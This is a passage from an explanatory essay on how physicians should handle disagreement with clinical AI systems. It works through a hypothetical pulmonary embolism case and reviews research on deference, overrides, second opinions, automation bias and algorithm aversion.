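Neither recommendation is obviously wrong. Pulmonary embolism in general kills up to 30% of untreated patients, but small clots in small arteries may not need treatment, especially if the patient is likely to bleed. Clinical guidelines leave the choice to the physician. PE-TER could also have recommended a short course of anticoagulants, which carries a lower risk of bleeding, or a drug that dissolves clots. In the story, PE-TER performs about as well as human clinicians and has been in routine use for more than five years. It "disagrees" with Dr Parker only in the sense that its output differs from the treatment she prefers.

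### The argument for deference

Deference means adopting the system's output in place of one's own judgment. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, give the best-known argument for it, which goes as follows:

1. In some areas of medicine, AI systems will eventually be more accurate, more reliable and better informed than the best practitioners.
2. Anyone who knows of a source that is better in all these respects should treat it as an expert and bring their own verdict into line with it.
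3. A practitioner with access to such a system should therefore adopt its verdict, unless something else outweighs this obligation.

Bjerring and Busch make clear that the first step is an assumption about the future. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, point out that most studies comparing AI with clinicians had serious flaws, and that matching doctors on a prepared dataset is different from matching them in a clinic. Pozzi and colleagues think that claims of superiority are still often inflated. PE-TER doesn't meet the assumption, since it is only as good as the clinicians.

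The second step relies on ordinary medical practice. A general practitioner who is unsure how to read an MRI scan should accept a specialist's reading, because the specialist knows more and makes fewer mistakes. Bjerring and Busch see no reason to treat a system differently if it outperforms the specialist in both respects. This is persuasive for reading a scan but less so for Dr Parker's decision, since nobody would expect even an excellent specialist to settle how much risk of bleeding this patient should accept.

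The third step has a broad exception. Bjerring and Busch accept that a doctor's practical know-how might excuse a departure from the system's advice, as might a patient's right to withdraw from AI-assisted care. They also accept that doctor and patient may look for another treatment when the recommended one conflicts with the patient's values. So the patient's fear of anticoagulants could count against PE-TER's advice even if PE-TER were far better than Dr Parker. Pozzi and colleagues object that the argument still treats a doctor's experience as an excuse for departing from the system, when it may be evidence about the patient.

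Bjerring and Busch offer some support for deference, but their main conclusion is that it conflicts with patient-centred medicine, which depends on shared decision-making. A doctor who adopts a verdict that nobody can explain cannot give the patient reasons for it. Bjerring and Busch leave this conflict unresolved.

A milder argument for deferring to the system applies even if the system is not superior. Pozzi and colleagues take it from Grote and Berens (2020), who imagine a dermatologist and a system that classify the same skin lesion differently, with similar confidence. Grote and Berens suggest that deferring would seem reasonable because the developers probably trained and validated the system on the opinions of several experts, so the dermatologist would in effect be disagreeing with a panel. But they also think it is hard to know how much weight to give the output without knowing how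 the algorithm produced it.

### Average accuracy and the individual patient

A system that is more accurate than the doctor on average may still be wrong about a particular patient. The doctor needs to know how often the system is right when the two disagree, which can differ from its overall accuracy. Suppose a doctor and a system each predict whether 1,000 patients will bleed seriously on full-dose treatment. The system is correct for 900 patients and the doctor for 850, and their predictions differ for 150. Exactly one of them is right in each of those 150 cases, so the system must be right in 100 and the doctor in 50.

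If the doctor has no other information, she should follow the system, which is right in two-thirds of the disputes. But suppose that in 30 of the disputed cases she has important information that the system lacks, such as that the patient takes over-the-counter ibuprofen, and that she is right in 24 of those 30. The best policy is then to follow the doctor in those 30 cases and the system in the other 120. This gives the right answer for 918 patients, compared with 900 if she always defers to the system and 850 if she never does.

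The improvement depends on the doctor recognising the 30 cases. If she believes she has special knowledge in all 150, the total falls back to 850. She should therefore be able to name the missing fact and say why it changes the risk. Pozzi and colleagues also want to give weight to a clinician's trained "gut feeling", which is hard to put into words. A hospital could test such feelings by recording them before the outcome is known. Without that record, a doctor can't easily tell good intuition from reluctance to change her mind.

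Access to information has measurably affected how clinicians compare with AI systems. Bjerring and Busch describe a system for reading retinal scans that had an error rate of 5.5%, against 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists in the study. The gap between the system and clinicians shrank considerably when clinicians could also see the patient's history and notes, as they normally would. Bjerring and Busch set this aside by assuming that future systems will have more information than any expert. A system that could read the whole record and listen to the consultation would leave Dr Parker with much less reason to think that she has information it lacks.

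PE-TER might also be wrong simply because it compared this patient with the wrong group. Pozzi and colleagues suppose that it recommends the full dose because this worked best for other patients who were stable and generally healthy, but this patient has kidney disease and a previous bleed. PE-TER is meant to adjust its advice for patients with a high risk of bleeding, so Dr Parker should first check whether it received the record of the earlier bleed.

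### The argument for overruling

Many guidelines favour the human's judgment. Pozzi and colleagues find versions of this view in the Montreal Declaration of 2018, the World Health Organization's guidance of 2021 and the American Medical Association's principles of 2024. The European Union's AI Act contains a similar power to disregard a system's output. The approach is attractive because a human can catch the system's errors, an identifiable person answers for the decision, and patients may accept AI more readily if they know a doctor makes the final decision.

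Pozzi and colleagues object that these documents rarely explain when an override is justified. FUTURE-AI, an international consensus guideline, calls for humans to overrule predictions "when necessary", which leaves each clinician to decide when that is. A doctor who distrusts all software could reject good advice and still comply with the guideline.

This objection is only partly fair. The guidelines mainly assign decision authority, and Dr Parker may be entitled to set PE-TER's advice aside even if doing so is a mistake. However, "when necessary" doesn't help her decide or give the hospital a standard for reviewing her decision. Pozzi and colleagues discuss an account of human control that does offer a standard, under which people should override a system when its behaviour fails to reflect the morally relevant reasons of those it affects, for example because it is incompatible with their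 values. The patient's fear of anticoagulants would be a reason to override PE-TER if the system took no account of it.

Overruling a machine can also do harm. Pozzi and colleagues give the example of the Smiler roller coaster at Alton Towers, where five people were seriously injured in 2015 after staff overrode a computerised safety system. They acknowledge that they know of no similar record for medical AI and that researchers have largely neglected the question. The comparison is also loose, because everybody wants to prevent a roller-coaster collision, while the best treatment for this patient depends partly on how bad a bleed would be compared with a clot.

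Another worry is that doctors waste information if they can only obey the system or overrule it. PE-TER's output might lead Dr Parker to reconsider and recommend a short course of anticoagulants, which Pozzi and colleagues describe as a middle way. The guidelines do not rule this out, since a doctor who may reject a recommendation may also learn from it. But a short course is not better simply because it lies between two proposals. It still exposes the patient to some of the bleeding risk that they fear, so Dr Parker would need a medical reason to prefer it to both alternatives.

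### Asking a second physician

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question if they are equally competent to answer it and have the same evidence. According to the equal weight view, someone who finds that a peer disagrees should give the peer's opinion as much weight as their own. If Dr Parker put the risk of a serious bleed at 12% and a peer put it at 4%, she should move towards 8%. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a version for doctors and algorithms that adds their probabilities for each possible diagnosis and rescales the results.

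Averaging makes sense only when both parties have the same evidence. If the colleague did not know about the earlier bleed, Dr Parker should mention it before either of them changes their estimate. With PE-TER, she may have no way to enter that information. Averaging also works best when the two parties make different mistakes, and it is doubtful that she and PE-TER do if developers trained the system on the decisions of doctors like her.

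Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, argue that a system cannot be a doctor's peer because it cannot exchange reasons. Two doctors who disagree can explain how they weighed the evidence, and one may persuade the other. A system only responds to data. A doctor might adjust its settings until the output looked sensible, but then she would just be confirming her own opinion. This leaves her unable to verify the output, and she has difficulty explaining why she rejects it.

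One proposed solution is the rule of disagreement. If an autonomous diagnostic system contradicts the physician's initial diagnosis, another physician must give a second opinion. If the system confirms the diagnosis, nothing more is needed. Luxton (2022) notes in *AI decision-support* that the rule keeps a physician in charge even as the systems become more autonomous.

Kempt and Nagel support the rule with a thought experiment. A doctor asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion, and the colleague gives a different diagnosis but dies before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel think the doctor should not simply adopt that diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it. The example supports only the narrower conclusion that the doctor cannot pass on the responsibility. The written diagnosis is still good evidence, and it would be strange to ignore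 it.

The rule works only if the doctor reaches a diagnosis before seeing the system's. *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), Kempt and Nagel's summary of their proposal, acknowledges that doctors might run the system first and fit their diagnosis to its output. Software that withholds its diagnosis until the doctor has entered one would make this harder.

In the example of 1,000 patients, the rule would send the 150 disputed cases to a second physician. This would improve on deference only if the second physician were right in more than two-thirds of them. Physicians who are right 85% of the time overall might not achieve that, because disputed cases are probably harder than most and doctors with the same training may make the same mistakes.

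The rule would also miss 50 cases in which the doctor and the system agree but are both wrong. Jongsma and Sand (2022) focus on this weakness in *Agree to disagree*. Two parties may reach the same conclusion for different reasons or by coincidence, so a doctor needs to justify treating agreement as confirmation. If that justification also requires a second physician, all 1,000 cases need review and the system saves no time, which they give as a reason to reject the rule.

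Jongsma and Sand are right that agreement can mislead, but that doesn't mean a hospital should treat agreement and disagreement alike. In the example, the shared answer is wrong in about 6% of agreements (50 of 850), while the doctor's answer is wrong in 67% of disputes. A hospital with few spare physicians could reasonably have them review the disputes and only a sample of the agreements.

Kempt and Nagel wrote their rule for diagnosis, but PE-TER and Dr Parker agree that the patient has a clot. Pozzi and colleagues extend the rule to treatment and then raise two objections. First, pulmonary embolism needs prompt treatment, so waiting for another opinion could harm the patient. Second, the second physician might recommend a different treatment, such as a drug to dissolve the clot, leaving Dr Parker with three proposals.

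The danger of delay matters less here because the patient is stable and Dr Parker's own plan is to wait and watch. It would be decisive if the patient were deteriorating with a large clot. Dr Parker could begin monitoring and telephone a colleague, but the rule would not help her on a night shift with no suitable colleague available. Kempt and Nagel make an exception for places without doctors, where the need for some diagnosis outweighs concerns about responsibility, but they give no rule for a doctor working alone.

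### Identifying the kind of disagreement first

Pozzi and colleagues object to choosing deference, overruling or a second opinion before asking what the disagreement is about, but they do not reject these approaches in every case. In their view, all three wrongly assume that doctor and system are opponents, that somebody must always resolve the dispute, that resolving it means deciding which side is the epistemic authority, and that agreement is unproblematic.

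The disagreement may be about the evidence, since PE-TER may have little more than the CT scan, while Dr Parker has seen and talked to the patient. It may be about how much weight the evidence deserves, such as how much a bleed some years ago should count against treatment today. It may also be about values, though PE-TER's advice is cautious about clots and Dr Parker's is cautious about bleeding, so both could reflect a principle of avoiding risk. People can also agree on the evidence but choose different treatments, or rely on different evidence and choose the same treatment.

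A doctor who knows why she and the system disagree can do more than obey or overrule it. She can suspend judgment and reconsider, look for more evidence or repeat a test. She can revise part of her opinion, such as how advanced a disease is, while keeping the diagnosis. She can also postpone treatment, change the dose, switch to another kind of treatment or refer the patient to a specialist.

Agreement between a doctor and a system needs some scrutiny too. Pozzi and colleagues use the term "false confirmation", from Rosenbacke and colleagues (2025), for cases in which both are wrong and their agreement makes the doctor more confident. If PE-TER had also recommended monitoring, but only because it had failed to detect the clot, Dr Parker might have felt reassured for no good reason.

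Their case against epistemic authority depends on the philosopher Keren's demanding definition, under which an authority's word gives people a reason to disregard their other evidence. Treating PE-TER that way would indeed be unwise. But PE-TER can be an epistemic authority on the risk of clots in the weaker sense of a source worth believing, and Dr Parker would still be free to consider everything else she knows.

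Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol could suit every kind of disagreement. They argue that leaving a disagreement open can make doctors more careful and more critical, though they support this with philosophical argument and comparisons with science and politics, not clinical data. Dr Parker can remain unsure who is right, but she cannot leave the treatment undecided, because withholding anticoagulants tonight is itself a decision. She can use the proposal to work out what to investigate, but it gives less help with what to do if she is still uncertain afterwards. Pozzi and colleagues leave more explicit criteria to future research.

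### Which disagreements should the patient settle?

Some disagreements are about facts alone. Pozzi and Jongsma, in *EMBRACING HUMAN-AI DISAGREEMENT IN MEDICINE*, describe a 68-year-old whose symptoms could come from a severe heart condition or a less urgent gut problem. The patient can refuse a test or accept a risk, but their preferences have no bearing on the diagnosis, which depends on evidence that the doctor is responsible for assessing.

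Dr Parker's case mixes facts and values, which some invented figures can separate. Suppose everyone accepts that, for every 100 patients like this one, full-dose treatment prevents three serious clots. PE-TER's estimate is that it also causes two serious bleeds, while Dr Parker expects six. This disagreement is about facts, but how bad a clot is compared with a bleed is a question of values. If a patient considers a clot r times as bad as a bleed, treatment is worthwhile when 3 × r is greater than the number of bleeds it causes.

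| How the patient rates a serious clot | Better choice if there are two extra bleeds (PE-TER) | Better choice if there are six (Dr Parker) |
|---|---|---|
| Half as bad as a bleed | Monitor (1.5 is less than 2) | Monitor (1.5 is less than 6) |
| As bad as a bleed | Treat (3 is more than 2) | Monitor (3 is less than 6) |
| Three times as bad as a bleed | Treat (9 is more than 2) | Treat (9 is more than 6) |

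The factual dispute affects the choice only if the patient rates a clot between two-thirds as bad and twice as bad as bleeding. A patient who rates a clot half as bad should choose monitoring whether PE-TER or Dr Parker is right about the risk, and one who rates it three times as bad should choose treatment either way. Dr Parker should ask about the patient's priorities early, because the answer may make it unnecessary to find out who is right.

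If the patient rates the two as equally bad, the decision depends on the number of bleeds, and the patient cannot determine that number by preferring one estimate. Dr Parker needs to look at studies of similar patients, check what information PE-TER received, or ask a colleague who knows more about bleeding risk. If the uncertainty remains, she should tell the patient so, give both figures, and explain which one she trusts more and why.

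The patient's fear may involve a factual mistake. Someone who bled badly on a high dose years ago may assume it will almost certainly happen again. Bjerring and Busch discuss a patient who dislikes a useful treatment because of a misunderstanding, and point out that a doctor can usually help by explaining her reasons. Dr Parker should correct any such error before treating the fear as a settled preference. If the patient understands the risks and still refuses anticoagulants, the refusal stands, however accurate PE-TER is. A single rating is also a simplification, because bleeds and clots vary in severity.

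### What opacity and explanations change

Dr Parker may not be able to tell whether she disagrees with PE-TER about the risks or about how much each outcome matters. A recommendation of "full dose" could come from a low estimate of bleeding risk, from a much heavier penalty for clots than for bleeds, or from both. Zhang and Zhang give three reasons why an algorithm may be opaque: the company keeps it secret, its users lack the technical knowledge to understand it, or it is too complex for anyone to follow. Regulation and education can help with secrecy and lack of knowledge, but not with complexity. When developers have explicitly chosen how heavily a system penalises a bleed, they can disclose that figure even if nobody can follow the rest of the model.

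The complexity comes from the way such systems learn. Engineers built older expert systems by interviewing specialists and writing down their rules, so they could retrace the steps behind an answer. A deep neural network passes data through many layers of simple units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections between units, of which there may be millions, until the outputs come close to the known answers. People can see the inputs and outputs but may be unable to explain why a given input led to a given output.

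Bjerring and Busch illustrate the consequences with a patient called Mary. A highly accurate network calculates that she has a 92% chance of developing an aggressive breast cancer. When she asks why her risk is so high, her doctor can only reply that the network is usually right. In a second version, the network recommends removing both breasts and gives a hormonal treatment, which Mary strongly prefers, a low chance of success. Her doctor can discuss side effects but can't explain why that chance is low. Bjerring and Busch conclude that she can't make a properly informed choice.

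*What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?* points out that people expect medical professionals to be able to reconstruct the reasoning behind a diagnosis, which is difficult if part of that reasoning came from an opaque system.

One reply is that medicine was already opaque, since doctors prescribed aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked. Bjerring and Busch answer that a doctor who prescribes a poorly understood drug can still say who took part in the trials and how researchers measured the effect, whereas a network might rely on a mixture of distance to work, coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy that means nothing to anyone. They are right about the network's internal workings, but a hospital can test a system on patients much as researchers test a drug, and report how often it was wrong and for whom. Gerdes argues in *Human-centered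 AI in Healthcare* that rigorous validation can achieve much of what people expect from explanations. Good test results would give Dr Parker a reason to take PE-TER's estimates seriously, though they would help less with this patient if few people in the tests had both kidney disease and a history of bleeding.

Developers can also add software that explains the system's answer afterwards. One such method, LIME, summarises which features of a case most influenced the output. Kempt and Nagel argue that this summary is not a reason in the way a colleague's explanation is, because the doctor has to interpret it using her own assumptions. Suppose the summary shows that the earlier bleed had little influence on PE-TER's advice. The bleed may matter little, the system may have lacked data on how serious it was, or a kidney test may have carried much of the same information. Dr Parker could easily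 choose whichever interpretation suits the opinion she already holds.

Explanations can make a doctor more confident without making her more accurate. Pozzi and colleagues cite Babic and colleagues (2021), who doubt that explanations improve users' understanding. They also cite Buçinca and colleagues (2021) for signs that explanations can backfire by giving users a false sense of justification. Bjerring and Busch see it as an advantage that explanations make people more willing to trust a system, but this does not help a doctor decide when to defer if trust in wrong advice rises as much as trust in right advice.

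A more useful check is to change an input and see what happens. Dr Parker could run PE-TER with and without the earlier bleed, if it shows its risk estimates as well as its recommendation. If the estimated risk of bleeding stays the same, she should find out whether the system takes the bleed into account, and be wary of its advice until she knows. If the estimate rises from 3% to 8%, close to her own figure, and the system still recommends a full dose, the disagreement may be about how much the risk matters rather than how large it is, and she should ask the patient.

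## Do doctors judge independently when an AI system advises them?

Dr Parker's checks are useful only if she suspects that PE-TER might be wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when available evidence shows it is wrong. Dr Parker would show this bias if she gave the full dose despite knowing about the earlier bleed. *Automation complacency* (Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes automation bias from complacency, in which people assume that a system is running smoothly and stop watching for problems. Dr Parker would be complacent if she never asked whether PE-TER had received the record of the bleed.

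Researchers usually study automation bias by giving clinicians deliberately wrong advice, so it is clear which advice they should reject. Most of this work is about diagnosis. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues found 140 studies from 2015 to 2025, which concentrated on interpreting diagnostic tests and less often examined the choice of treatment. The results therefore apply less directly to decisions like Dr Parker's, which may have no single right answer.

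### Biased advice and the limits of explanations

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including X-rays and laboratory results, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They assessed two cases alone and six with predictions from an AI model. In three of the six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model. Malcom and Smith explain in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that one version predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older.

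Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heatmap showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on.

| Help from the model | Clinicians' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% |

The heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost, and the confidence interval (−2.7 to 7.2) includes zero. They highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which should have exposed the bias. But a heatmap shows which features influenced a model, and clinicians still have to recognise that those features are irrelevant.

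Heatmaps do not clearly help doctors when the AI's advice is good, either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding an explanation raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) quotes a state bill's author, who cites the fall from 73% to 62% to argue that keeping a human in the loop does not solve every problem with AI in healthcare. The fall does show that clinicians often miss errors of this kind, but it doesn't measure how often real systems make them, because Jabbour and colleagues introduced the bias themselves in half of the cases with AI.

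### Wrong advice from language models

More recent trials use language models, which give advice in fluent prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received error-free recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

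Physicians given error-free advice scored an average of 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole gap arose in the three cases with flawed advice, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in each. Using the advice was optional, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group used it.

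The trial had no group without AI, so it shows that flawed advice is worse than good advice but not that it is worse than none. In an earlier American trial with a similar scoring system, doctors without AI scored 74%, almost the same as the flawed-advice group in Pakistan. Flawed advice may therefore have been no worse than none, but the two trials used different doctors and cases, so this comparison can't establish that.

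Another experiment did have a baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI support pushed accuracy significantly below what they achieved alone. Correct support made an accurate decision ten times as likely. (The figure presumably refers to odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold.)

Some evidence from real clinics points the other way. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without help from a chatbot called PreA. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the notes showed no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The paper presents this as compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's text. It is weaker evidence that they judged independently, because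 the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly suggested what the doctors would have done anyway. Researchers could test for independent judgment by planting errors in the chatbot's advice, but doing so with real patients would be unethical.

### Does experience protect doctors?

In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a critical review, explains that the first ten suggestions were always correct, to make the system credible. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

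| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong AI suggestion. According to the review, these figures should not be applied directly to practice because the AI was simulated.

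Other physicians did better in the experiments reported in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025), in which 153 primary care physicians and 623 lay people diagnosed skin conditions with AI help. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing explanation, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics. Medical students were more likely to accept the wrong advice. Xu suggests that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while for novices it becomes part of the evidence.

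Such knowledge doesn't help when a doctor has to learn about a new treatment from its results. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians in the final sample, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians saw each result immediately, so they had enough information to discover that the labels were wrong.

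The physicians did not use it. The labels influenced whom they treated, and they struggled to learn from the outcomes that the labels were wrong. The labels influenced physicians who rated the AI as less reliable about as much as they influenced the others. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the physicians failed to notice that as well.

An invented example shows how a false label can seem correct. Suppose 70% of patients recover with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label, and a doctor gives it to 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 18 of the 30 others. On average, 19.5 of the first group recover (70% of 27 plus 20% of 3) and 15 of the second (70% of 18 plus 20% of 12). More "highly sensitive" patients recover only because more of them received the drug. To find the mistake, the doctor would have to compare treated with untreated patients under each label.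 Vinas and colleagues deliberately gave the physicians no medical history or other information, so the experiment tests learning from outcomes, not ordinary clinical judgment.

### Doctor, system and the two together

Even if doctors sometimes follow bad advice from an AI system, the two together might still do better than either alone. Discussions of this possibility usually start with a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases using conventional resources, either with or without GPT-4. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who used only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes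 these results as sobering for supporters of human-AI collaboration.

A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, also from 2024, found a similar pattern across 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. According to a summary in Medical Economics (*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?*, 2026), adding AI improved people's performance when they were better than the AI, but adding a person when the AI was better made the results worse than the AI's own.

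*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger and Herzog, 2025) re-analyses all 74 studies behind that meta-analysis and argues that its pessimistic conclusion reflects experiments that paid too little attention to human learning. A doctor who has used a system for two years may know where it tends to fail, which nobody can learn in an hour. The experiments by Vinas and colleagues suggest that seeing outcomes is not always enough to learn this, though a real doctor could also discuss mistakes with colleagues.

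*Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 52 clinical studies. It found that AI could improve clinicians' performance, especially that of junior clinicians, but that clinicians and AI together rarely achieved full complementarity ("1 + 1 > 2" in the paper's title).

Researchers have also started to change how doctors and AI systems work together, because giving doctors access to a chatbot may not show what collaboration can achieve. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (2025) describes a trial with 60 physicians who first received training on language models. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested workflows that treat the AI as a collaborator. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*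 (2026) tested AI suggestions during spoken consultations. It concludes from recent work that training and collaborative workflows may bring larger benefits than access alone, although its own results included a sign of overreliance.

Meanwhile the systems have improved. In August 2026 Ezekiel Emanuel, who co-wrote the paper on four models of the doctor-patient relationship, published an essay in *JAMA* with three co-authors. Medical Economics reports that they argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, having a doctor correct its errors is likely to make care worse. In one study they cite, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, they make an exception for radiology because AI alone has not reliably outperformed physicians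 there.

The argument depends on the word "consistently", and the essay acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from simulations. A written case already contains the facts somebody thought relevant, which removes much of the advantage a doctor gains from seeing and talking to the patient. Some comparisons also handicap the doctors. In a study of a Microsoft system, they worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, who co-wrote the essay, have a financial interest in the outcome. Neal runs the AI healthcare company Curai Health, and Vinod has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

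Judgments can also be combined without giving one doctor the final say over one system. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which groups of several people and several AI systems produced the most reliable diagnoses. People and systems tended to make different mistakes, so each could compensate for the other. This study, too, used written cases rather than real patients.

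### Correct advice that doctors reject

A doctor can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject find algorithm aversion, in which people distrust and override an algorithm's advice even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate. The effect is strongest among highly trained experts.

Direct evidence about doctors is thin. The trial by Goh and colleagues is suggestive, because physicians who had GPT-4 scored far below GPT-4 itself and must have missed much of what it could offer. The Lifespan Research Institute, describing the Stanford group's research, says that physicians often dismissed valid suggestions. But it also offers prompting as another explanation, since the researchers wrote careful prompts while many physicians typed short questions, as they would into a search engine. Those physicians may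 never have seen the right answer, in which case they did not reject it.

A better test would record the system's advice, the doctor's first opinion and the final decision for every case, then establish the correct answer independently. It would measure how often doctors reject correct advice as well as how often they reject wrong advice. The trials with planted errors mainly measure the rejection of wrong advice.

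### What is the power to override worth?

An override is a clinician's decision to set the system's output aside. The effect of overrides on accuracy depends on the share of right outputs and the share of wrong outputs that the clinician overrides. Suppose a system is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a clinician overrides 8% of its right outputs and 40% of its wrong ones. The overrides lose 7.2 correct cases and gain at most 4, so accuracy falls from 90% to at most 86.8%, even though the clinician is five times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one.

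To find the break-even point, let p be the system's accuracy, a the share of right outputs that she overrides and b the share of wrong ones. If every override of a wrong output leads to the right decision, the final accuracy is

p − (p × a) + ((1 − p) × b)

Overriding improves on the system only when (1 − p) × b is greater than p × a, or b / a is greater than p / (1 − p). Here p is the share of the system's outputs that are right, and a and b are the shares of right and wrong outputs that the clinician overrides. For a system that is right 90% of the time, p / (1 − p) is 9, so she must override wrong outputs at more than nine times the rate at which she overrides right ones. If she rejects 8% of right outputs, she needs to catch more than 72% of the wrong ones. If she rejects more than about 11% of right outputs, she does worse than the system even if she catches every error.

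The requirement becomes much stricter as systems improve.

| System's accuracy | Break-even ratio of b to a | Most right outputs she can reject if she catches 40% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 17% |
| 90% | 9 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.4% |

Doctors can meet the requirement if they override selectively. Under the best policy for the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the doctor overrode 24 of the system's 100 wrong predictions and 6 of its 900 right ones. The override rate was therefore 36 times as high for wrong predictions (24%) as for right ones (0.67%).

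The doctor gains at most 4 cases, because she may replace a wrong answer with another wrong answer. If her replacements are right only half the time, she gains 2 cases and the break-even ratio doubles to 18. But some errors do more harm than others. If each wrong output she catches would have done three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, her 4 gains count as 12 and outweigh the 7.2 losses.

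The calculation also assumes that each case has a right answer that does not depend on the patient's wishes, so it does not cover a doctor who does not follow the advice because the patient has refused the treatment.

Few hospitals could give values for a and b. Neither can be calculated from rates of agreement between doctors and a system, such as those from Utah's programme for renewing prescriptions with AI, because these rates combine correct and mistaken agreement.

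### Time, batch approval and the order of work

Doctors need time to check a system's output. Saadeh and colleagues name time pressure and workload as causes of complacency. They argue that if nobody could assess the reasons for a recommendation in a reasonable clinical time, the software is replacing the doctor's decision, even if the company sells it as decision support. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify.

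The trials may underestimate this problem. The physicians in Pakistan had on average 12.5 minutes per case, and those in the study by Goh and colleagues spent around nine. None of these trials randomly varied how much time doctors had, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Batch approval, in which a doctor signs off many outputs together, saves time by leaving most of them unread. Suppose the clinician in the override example approves 100 outputs but reads only 20, chosen at random. On average, 18 of those will be right and 2 wrong. If she overrides them at the same rates as before, she loses 1.44 cases and gains at most 0.8, so accuracy is about 89.4%. This is better than the 86.8% she got by reading all 100, but only because she has fewer chances to overrule the system, and signing the other 80 outputs unread does nothing to improve their accuracy.

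She would do better to choose which outputs to open. If the software could flag 20 cases that contained 8 of the 10 errors, then at the same rates she would correct 3.2 errors and introduce 0.96, raising accuracy to about 92.2%. But software can't always identify its own errors. None of the studies here is a trial of batch approval, but its risk is plausible, since a long run of correct outputs gives a doctor little reason to look closely at the next one.

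A doctor who commits to a judgment before seeing the system's output can compare the two. Columbia DBMI reports that in the dermatology study, doctors and lay people were more likely to defer to the AI's recommendation when they saw it first. The effect on physicians was particularly strong when a language model explained the recommendation. This supports the idea of software that withholds its diagnosis until the doctor has entered one, which Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement raises.

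In the 52 studies reviewed by Liu and colleagues, however, clinicians gained more from AI when they saw the case and the output together than when they made an initial judgment first. Both findings could be true if seeing the output at once makes doctors more willing to accept all advice. That would raise average accuracy when the advice is usually right, but leave more of its errors uncorrected. Judging first therefore makes most sense when a system's errors are common or dangerous. The comparison between studies is also less reliable than a randomised test, because the studies may have differed in other ways.

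### Training, warnings and feedback

A trial in Pakistan found automation bias among 44 physicians even though all of them had taken a 20-hour training course. The training may still have reduced the bias, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

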